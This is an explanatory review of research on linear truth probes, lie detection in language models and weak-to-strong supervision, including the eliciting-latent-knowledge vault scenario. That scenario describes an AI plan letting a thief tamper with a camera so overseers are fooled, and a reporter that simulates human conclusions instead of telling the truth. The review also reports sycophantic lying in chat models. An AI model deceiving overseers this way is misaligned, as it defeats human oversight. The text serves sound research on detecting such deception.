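To find directions at both ends of this spectrum, they fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they could still fit probes that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others.

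The joint probe succeeds even though it must score true statements higher in ordinary prompts and lower in prompts requesting dishonesty. No linear probe could do this if the activations encoded only the statement's literal truth and the type of prompt, as two separate coordinates, because a linear probe cannot compute exclusive-or. The activations must therefore also encode something like the product of the two. So the direction that works in every domain is closer to honesty as the user would understand it than to literal truth.

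Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a chat assistant, seems to make truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic lying. Probes trained on four ordinary kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in that of the 8-billion-parameter model. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but a weaker overlap between two probes doesn't show what causes the behaviour.

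### When truth and obedience coincide

In ordinary training data for probes, the true answer is usually also the one a well-behaved assistant should give. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In one test, a user asks Llama 3.3 70B to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while a false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe trained on plain true and false statements, including negations, had an AUROC of 0.07, meaning it ranked false answers in the requested format above true answers in the wrong format almost every time.

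The researchers then added training questions in which the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer. The resulting probe was still linear and scored 1.0 on the brackets test. They had designed its training data to remove this confusion, so a harder test was whether it could recognize true answers when the prompt told the model to act as, for instance, a flat-earther. It scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for a similar probe trained without the extra questions. But on a different model, an earlier probe that passed the test for obedience and two related tests scored only 0.171 with the role-playing prompts, so other confusions probably remain.

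*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a prompt gives Gemma-2-9B a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit is always the answer the game requires. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while a probe trained on both groups scored 1.0 on the same activations.

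The truth was linearly decodable throughout, so the low score does not show that the model stopped representing it when it lied. The training data had left open which of two labels the probe should learn. Negation causes the same ambiguity. The game is a much easier case than most, though, because the prompt states the secret bit and the probe may only be decoding a retained copy of it. The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples.

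### Different directions with similar outputs

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that 50 questions can be enough to estimate a useful direction. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right answer, then averaged the differences across questions. They used this direction to choose among multiple-choice answers in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

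On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this method was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from between 29% and 40% to between 72% and 81%. We can't tell from a comparison with this baseline how much of the gain could have come from wording alone.

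The directions were specific to their tasks. In the three smallest models, the ARC direction improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for TruthfulQA's own direction. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the ARC direction reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points. It also failed to identify better answers when the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. The researchers attribute this failure to the different format.

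Armstrong and colleagues also compared the directions for ARC, TruthfulQA and biology questions. They found that most pairs were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.17, and concluded that the models represent different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces. The transfer results support some separation, but the angles alone are weak evidence for it.

Two probes can have very different weights and almost the same output. Suppose one activation coordinate has variance 100 and an independent one has variance 0.01. Probes with weights (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. But their weights differ only on the second coordinate, which barely varies, so the correlation between their outputs is +0.98.

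Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test activations, which gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. This correlation corresponds to the geometry of functions used in the proofs. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A strong relationship is partly to be expected, because a good probe for the test domain has scores that closely follow the labels. Any other probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores will usually classify the domain well too.

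### How a linear truth direction could form

Training a model to predict text does not directly reward it for representing whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it can do so indirectly. If false statements tend to appear together, detecting one helps a model predict what comes next. In a set of news articles where annotators had marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false, two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

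Their simplified training data contain sequences of two claims, such as "Paris France Rome Italy". Both countries are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. A model that has memorized the facts can predict the second country better if it knows whether the first was correct. With many possible countries, this knowledge reduces its loss by one bit per sequence when ρ is 0.5 and by about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

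In the one-layer model they analyse, attention adds up a contribution from the city and one from the country. Leaving out scale factors, these are:

- from a city: its correct country minus the city itself
- from a country: its correct city minus the country itself

For the true pair Paris and France, the sum is (France − Paris) + (Paris − France) = 0. For the false pair Paris and Italy, the sum is (France − Paris) + (Rome − Italy), and nothing cancels. If these four vectors are all perpendicular and each has length 1, the second sum has squared length 4, so a false pair leaves a longer vector than a true one.

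A linear probe can't use this difference before further processing, because its score for a pair is a number for the city plus a number for the country, and whether the two match is another exclusive-or. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the model without layer normalization has no linear separator at this position.

Layer normalization, a standard step in language models, rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. Suppose for simplicity that every pair has the same extra component of length 1, for instance from the encoding of its position in the text. After the model divides by the vector's total length, this component is 1 for a true pair but 1/√5, or about 0.45, for a false one. Normalization thus turns a difference in length into a difference along one direction, which a linear probe can detect.

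A one-layer model trained with ρ = 0.99 memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches. A linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and only in the activations that follow the normalization step. Small transformers trained on natural-language facts showed a similar pattern.

Ravfogel and colleagues also found signs of the proposed incentive in Llama-3-8B, a real pretrained model. The correct answer in a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the activations along the truth direction partly counteracted this. These results fit the hypothesis but don't show that Llama computes truth by the cancellation described above, which the researchers present as one possible mechanism.

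The mechanism also doesn't explain why different topics would share a direction, because each experiment trained a model on a single relation, such as which language a person speaks. And "true" here means the answer that appears most often in the training data, so if most of the text repeated the same error, the model would treat that error as true.

### What the proofs need from a truth direction

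The misfit theorem concerns one set of inputs at a time. It doesn't require a probe trained in one domain to work in another, so poor transfer doesn't refute the assumption of linear decodability. Ying and colleagues' joint probe is evidence that truth, or at least honesty, can be nearly linear over a mixture of domains. They also cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

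The evidence that language models represent truth along a linear direction is strongest for simple facts the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that in small models, the more facts a model couldn't produce, the worse a single truth axis performed relative to a full linear probe. For counting and multi-step arithmetic, even a probe trained on the task itself may perform poorly.

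A high AUROC can also hide part of the remainder. Suppose true and false statements score 4 and 2 in one domain, and 1 and −1 in another. The AUROC is 1 in each domain, but no single cut-off classifies both correctly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a similar shift when it applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. The direction still separated true statements from false ones, but the scores had a different offset. A probe trained on both formats could correct for this offset if the format is also linearly decodable, but training only on plain text provides no signal for learning the correction.

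It is a much stronger claim that one direction is valid for all domains and that labels from a few of them are enough to find it. The successful joint probes were trained on correct labels from every domain, including examples of sycophantic lies. A supervisor who can check only simple facts can't provide all of those labels.

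## Which concepts do models encode nonlinearly, and what does a successful probe prove?

Researchers have tried to read many concepts besides truth with linear probes. The idea behind this work is the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form, as Lee and colleagues set it out, is that neural networks encode some concepts as directions in their activations. Its strong form is that they encode every concept this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a concept not encoded linearly wasn't one of the "some".

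Neither form is specific enough for weak supervision, which depends on the one concept the supervisor is meant to teach. Lee and colleagues' own version applies to a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. It holds if some linear function of the activations predicts the concept with an average loss below a chosen tolerance. With squared-error loss, the smallest tolerance a concept can meet is its nonlinear remainder, ε.

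*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong form as almost certainly false for Transformers, although some human-interpretable concepts are approximately linear. The known exceptions to linearity differ in how much they would hinder a linear student.

### Circles and onions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one direction to represent. The days of the week lay in calendar order around a circle, and so did the months. To test whether models use the circle, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama got 29. They then moved an activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its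 average value. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

A linear probe can read both coordinates of a circle, the cosine and the sine, but it can answer a yes/no question perfectly only if a straight line separates the two answers. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so it can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days. It can't separate the seven months that have 31 days from the five shorter ones, because long and short months mostly alternate. The best line gets 8 of the 12 months right, while always answering "yes" gets 7. With the answers coded as +1 and −1, ε is about 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. A linear student could learn the lengths of the months only if the model also stored them somewhere other than the circle.

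Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between the days encode the time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found that 99.8% of the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring. Because clock time varies mostly along its own direction, the best-known exception to linear encoding is milder than it first appeared.

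Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that is much harder for a linear probe to read. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry everything forward in a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored a symbol in the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by the size of the vector in that direction. To repeat the sequence, the network reads the symbol with the largest vector, subtracts that vector, then does the same with the next largest until it has read every symbol.

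A one-coordinate version shows why linear probes fail. Let b₁ and b₂ be independent fair ±1 bits, and let the activation be b₁ + 0.1b₂. The sign of the activation gives b₁, and subtracting b₁ leaves 0.1b₂, which gives b₂. But the four possible activations, in order, are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, and b₂ alternates between −1 and +1 across them, so no single cut-off classifies b₂ correctly for more than three of the four. The ε for b₂ is 0.99.

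In networks with 48 or 64 coordinates, Csordás and colleagues could not change a chosen symbol by editing a linear subspace, but edits based on magnitude worked 83% to 87% of the time. At 64 coordinates, a small neural-network probe also failed to decode the whole sequence at once, so even a nonlinear probe's failure doesn't prove that information is missing. Networks with 512 or more coordinates, however, gave each position its own linear subspace.

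Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might develop similar codes, because they track an enormous number of features in relatively few coordinates. But having few coordinates does not necessarily require a nonlinear code, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and read out linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained large language model that computes with a nonlinearly encoded variable.

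Rarely mentioned facts may be a more practical problem for weak supervision than circular or onion-like representations. Lee and colleagues describe tests of whether a linear map can turn a model's activations for one thing, such as a country, into those for a related thing, such as its capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such maps existed for relations whose pairs often appeared together in the pretraining text, but not for relations whose pairs appeared together less often, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of relation well. Weak supervision could therefore target a relation that the student has learned but does not encode linearly.

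### The Othello board

Sometimes a concept looks nonlinear because the experimenter describes it differently from how the model represents it. The standard example is the earlier Othello model. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board and flipping the discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained the model on lists of moves, without any information about the rules or the existence of a board. Nonlinear probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations, but linear probes did much worse, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

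In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same trained model but changed the probes' labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the player about to move.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess each square's likeliest state at that move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
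| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Since colour is the product of ownership and turn, the nonlinear probe could recover it but the linear one could not. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the model that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which suggests that the model computes the board relative to the current player.

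The result has held up in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the new labels worked even for a single-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them.

Nanda and colleagues give another example, from physics, of how the choice of concept matters. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects, so a model might store the squared distance, which would encode the square linearly but the distance itself nonlinearly.

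An experimenter can choose new labels, but a weakly supervised student has to learn whatever its supervisor labels. If the supervisor labels discs by colour, a linear student on this model will miss much of the target, even if the model tracks the board well. If every training position comes from Black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, and the student will appear to learn colour almost perfectly. On White's turns, it will get the colour of nearly every disc wrong. Some truth probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones in the same way. Converting the labels to "mine" and "yours" would solve the problem, but only someone who knew how the model encodes the board would think to do this.

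### When any labels would fit

A probe can also succeed without revealing anything about the model. A linear probe on d activations has d + 1 parameters, including the constant. It can fit any labelling of d + 1 or fewer training examples, as long as no example's activations are redundant, because it has at least as many unknowns as equations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe could fit any labelling of 4,097 statements. Even with 8,194 statements, a linear boundary would exist for half of all labellings. Poulis and colleagues trained their probe on 1,116 statements about cities, so only its performance on the 478 they held out is evidence about the model.

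Testing a probe on held-out text does not rule out memorization if the text repeats words from training. A probe that predicts each word's part of speech, for example, could do well by memorizing one answer per word, because most words in the test text also occur in the training text. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on a control task. For parts of speech, the control task assigns each distinct word a random tag and keeps it fixed throughout the text. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that had similar accuracy on parts of speech.

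Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags, can reflect the representation as well as memorization by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got about 94% of real tags right and 74% of random ones. The score on random tags may be high partly because the representation encodes which word is present, which lets a probe learn any tag assigned to that word.

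That ambiguity matters less for weak supervision, because either explanation is a problem. A student that can learn an arbitrary tag for each word can also learn its supervisor's arbitrary mistakes about particular words. It will then repeat those mistakes whenever the words appear in new text.

Researchers can design control tasks for other shortcuts too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Transplants from earlier steps succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the step. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same step. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

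Powerful nonlinear probes are harder to trust. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any algorithm to any neural network. In its experiments, such maps worked almost perfectly even on networks with random weights. They continued to work on new inputs, so a held-out test doesn't rule out this kind of spurious success.

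### Decodable but unused

A good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. To test whether it does, researchers change the encoding and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Nanda and colleagues added a chosen square's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the model's activations, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped a disc this way, the model made an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The nonlinear editing method from the original study averaged 0.12.

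Even a successful intervention may not reveal everything the model does. Late in the game, the Othello model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves, so it probably has more than one way of computing them. The effect of an intervention can also depend on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday circle near the output, the model's predictions changed smoothly, as if the circle were continuous, but the same movement at layer 2 changed them in abrupt steps. They also cite work in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle for the calculation.

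The proofs about linear students require a concept to be decodable, but they don't require the original model to use it. A new output layer on a frozen representation can read unused information as easily as information the original model relies on. The unused information may help the student express the target, but it may also help the student copy a supervisor's error.

### Combinations that nobody asked for

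In 2024, Samuel Marks reported that language models seem to encode many such leftovers. He took statements about cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on Llama-2-13B could detect which name was present and whether the statement contained "not". They could also decode the exclusive-or of these two facts almost perfectly, although the model had no obvious use for it. Similar combinations of unrelated words were also decodable.

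Marks found this hard to reconcile with how well probes usually transfer. Let a be the concept the probe should learn and b an unrelated fact, both coded as ±1. If b is +1 throughout training, a and a·b are the same label. Suppose the activations encode a with size A and a·b with size X, along perpendicular directions. By the earlier calculation for truth and negation, a difference-of-means probe's score is then proportional to (A² + X²)·a in training and to (A² − X²)·a when b changes to −1. If A and X are equal, the second score is zero whatever a is, so any change of topic or style could make the probe fail. But a truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's.

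Researchers who replied suggested that the basic features are more prominent than their combinations, and Marks's data gave this some support. The presence of "not" appeared in the most prominent direction and the name in the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth on. If X is half of A, changing b reduces the score to 60% of its training size, but the score keeps the right sign.

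*Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar asymmetry in a small artificial network. A basic feature and an exclusive-or were both linearly decodable, but the weights for reading the exclusive-or had a squared norm almost six times as large. A penalty on large weights would therefore favour the basic feature.

Why the combinations appear is less clear. When Marks scrambled the model's weights, a probe could decode the exclusive-or of the name and "not" no better than the 75% accuracy that the two separate facts allow. This suggests that training produces the combinations. They might be useful, since "not" reverses the meaning of other features. They might also be side effects, if the presence of one feature slightly changes how the model computes another. The combinations also don't appear everywhere. A researcher who tried a similar test on a different model, with product reviews, reached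 only about 75%.

A model can't linearly encode every combination of its features exactly. A linear probe on 4,096 activations, with a constant, can produce at most 4,097 linearly independent functions. Representing all functions of 12 independent fair bits requires 4,096, but 13 bits require 8,192, so 4,097 is too few for them. A model can store many more features than it has activations if few are active at once, because they can share coordinates with little interference.

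The combinations that a model does encode can reduce the gain from weak supervision. In the earlier three-bit example, the target was x₁, and the supervisor gave the opposite answer whenever x₂ and x₃ were both +1. Its errors were products of bits, so a student with only the separate bits dropped them. Adding products to the student's representation brings the errors back:

| Student's features | Student's squared error | Gain | Student's accuracy |
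|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and three bits | ¼ | ¾ | 100% |
| The same, plus products of two bits | ¾ | ¼ | 75% |
| The same, plus the product of all three | 1 | 0 | 75% |

The target is linearly decodable in every row, so a probe trained on enough true labels would always score perfectly. Adding a product helps when the target contains that product, as in the two-bit exclusive-or example.

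## Do strong models also represent what the supervisor would say?

A model that learns to predict human text must also learn to predict human mistakes. Its representation may therefore contain both what is true and what a given person would say about it. If a linear probe can read what the supervisor would say, the representation has a supervisor-simulating direction. Such a direction is a worse problem for weak supervision than an arbitrary error in the student's span, because it fits the weak labels perfectly.

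### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by predicting what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and choosing a plan whose footage looks good to people. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict that footage, the system must also predict the tampering. The researchers want to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal computation.

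People can supply reliable answers only for scenes they understand. At least two reporters would fit those answers. A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond's location inside the system and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. When people's conclusions are correct, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, but their answers differ when the footage would fool people. If the training labels contain any human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

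Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it would produce the simulator, so their counterexamples aren't evidence of how likely that is. They call it plausible, at first sight, that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. Their argument doesn't depend on linearity, but with a linear student we can calculate whether training produces the honest reporter or the simulator.

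### Truth against the supervisor's answer

Let t be the truth and a the supervisor's answer, both ±1, with a used as the label. They agree on 90% of inputs, so the average of t·a is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The student has two activations, c·t and a, where c sets how prominent the truth is relative to the supervisor's answer.

Ordinary least squares puts a weight of 1 on a and 0 on t for any c, because this fits every label exactly. The student therefore copies its supervisor's labels even though the truth is perfectly decodable. It would also copy any other supervisor error that lies in the student's span.

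Now add a ridge penalty of strength 1, and write the student's output as u·t + v·a. The weight on the activation c·t is then u/c, so the penalty is u²/c² + v². The student minimizes

(1 − v)² + u² − 1.6·u·(1 − v) + u²/c² + v²

The first three terms are the mean squared error on the labels. Setting the derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives

u·(1 + 1/c²) = 0.8·(1 − v)

v = 0.5 − 0.4u

and substituting the second equation into the first gives

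u = 0.4 / (0.68 + 1/c²)

When the supervisor is wrong, a = −t and the student outputs (u − v)·t. This has the right sign if u > v, which requires u above 0.357 and c above about 1.51.

| c | Weight on truth, u | Weight on supervisor's answer, v | Output when the truth is +1 and the supervisor says −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.356 | 0.358 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
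| 5 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 |

As c passes 1.51, the student's accuracy jumps from 90% to 100%, although every label it trained on came from the supervisor.

Prominence alone isn't always enough. For a penalty r and an average product ρ between t and a, the same calculation gives the condition

c² > r / (ρ·r + ρ² − 1)

provided the denominator is positive. With ρ = 0.8, this requires r to be above 0.45. Under a weaker penalty, the student sides with its supervisor however large c is. With r = 1, the supervisor must be right more than about 81% of the time, since otherwise the truth explains too little of the labels.

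The number of weak labels also matters, because r is measured against the average error per example. If an experimenter keeps the penalty on the total error fixed, doubling the number of labels halves r, so collecting more weak labels can make a truthful student imitate the supervisor instead.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students of every size copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to fit the mistakes and the researchers didn't stop training early.

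The extra training term that rewards confidence made students agree with their supervisors even less, mainly on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. In a few settings, students agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels they had trained on.

The order of learning also fits a prominent truth feature. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. For such pairs on the language tasks, stopping at the most accurate moment raised the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points compared with choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels. With the confidence term, the same comparison gave a difference of only about 5 points. (Finding that moment requires true labels, so this isn't a usable method.)

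These results are encouraging, but the supervisors were small language models. A large model probably learns little during pretraining about the errors a GPT-2-sized classifier makes, whereas its training text contains many human errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that imitation may be harder to avoid with human supervisors than in their setup. When they put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, nearly all of the gain disappeared, which supports the warning.

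Christiano and colleagues give another reason why the trend with size might reverse. Translating the system's knowledge can become more complex as the system grows, while the complexity of simulating a person depends only on the person. If it does, imitating the person eventually becomes simpler than translating.

### Looking for truth and finding Alice

Much of the evidence on prominence comes from attempts to find truth without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the contrast-pair method described earlier. The method adds "yes" and then "no" to each question, and trains a probe to assign the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimize

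(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes contradictions and the second penalizes indecision. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy such a test.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve zero contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are then zero, whether the property is "Alice would say yes" or "the answer is yes". The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

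Researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They modified the prompts to describe Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and to include a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on true labels still worked well, so the sentiment was linearly decodable but less prominent than Alice's opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

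Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could pass this test without representing Alice's beliefs, by detecting only whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. That explanation doesn't work for another of their experiments, in which Alice never states an opinion on the final question. She answers the example questions correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On questions about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, and the rest mostly gave the right one. These probes differed only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

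*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reports the same weakness in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when its tense was changed. The researchers suggest that agreement with a character is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

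They also used political statements whose truth was unrelated to their leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than truth. One of these methods was a probe trained on correct labels for simple number comparisons, so training on correct labels from an easy domain didn't prevent the failure.

### A model that errs only for Bob

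Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that let them separate truth from a known pattern of error. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks. The 96 resulting "quirky" models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

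The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts with true labels, then applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the true label is also the model's answer, so a probe could have learned to predict either. Probes on the middle layers mostly still predicted the truth when the model answered as Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong answer instead.

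In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, probes trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and probes trained on true labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The probes generally transferred better in more capable models.

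Probes trained on Bob's answers and then applied to Alice's prompts again didn't simply match the model's output. This would make sense if the model encodes Bob's answer even when it answers as Alice.

The models thus still represented the truth after fine-tuning taught them to output something else. But the fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, and the successful probes were trained on true labels. A weakly supervised student, by contrast, has only Bob's labels and no correct examples from Alice.

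### Whose belief is it?

Psychologists use stories in which a character misses an important event to test whether children understand false beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang gave such stories to Mistral-7B in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about what the jug contains follows each version. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the statement is true and, separately, whether Noor believes it.

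They probed each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Many heads encoded the truth. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both, so a linear probe could distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief.

The representations also affected behaviour. Without intervention, Mistral answered only 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly. Pushing its activations in the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false" raised that to 66%, but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Pushing them in a random direction had no effect.

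Truth was easier to find than the character's belief in this model, which is the favourable case in the ridge example. This isn't universal, since *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in a video-and-language model encoded a character's belief. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while representations of the all-knowing viewpoint are fairly stable. An unstable feature is harder for a student to use to imitate its supervisor. But unlike these characters, a person who labels training data usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so the student would have to infer that person's habits from the labels.

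A person's opinion can also affect how statements score along the truth direction itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it played historical characters. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05 after the model was fine-tuned to play that character. The model had adopted the character's identity in 98% of its answers, so its words had changed far more than its apparent representation of truth. Even so, for all 15 characters, the role-play raised the scores of these falsehoods relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected.

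Other kinds of training can change what a model represents as true. In the same study, fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented facts and found that truth probes could then classify the invented facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. This can't happen in the ridge example, where t stays fixed. If weak labels change what the model represents as true, a truth direction recovered afterwards would reproduce the supervisor's mistake.

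### Telling the two directions apart

Consistency checks are appealing because they need no labels, but a person's beliefs can be consistent too. One reply is that only a few features will pass, so researchers could list them and pick out the truth. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

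Searching for consistent labels also tends to find concepts that are already salient to the model. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. It performed no better than chance when the "better" poem in each pair was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

Christiano and colleagues see more promise in comparing answers across scenes. A human simulator might report tampering in one scene but deny it in a nearly identical one where the tampering is invisible. They object that a simulator could also learn to keep its answers consistent across scenes, but they don't consider this objection decisive.

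Another option is to read the answer early in the computation, before the model has computed what people will see. Mallen and colleagues' probes transferred better from middle layers than from late ones, which supports this approach. But the order can be reversed. In a counterexample by Christiano and colleagues, a thief tampers with the camera and then decides whether to steal the diamond, so the system can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can predict whether the diamond will be safe.

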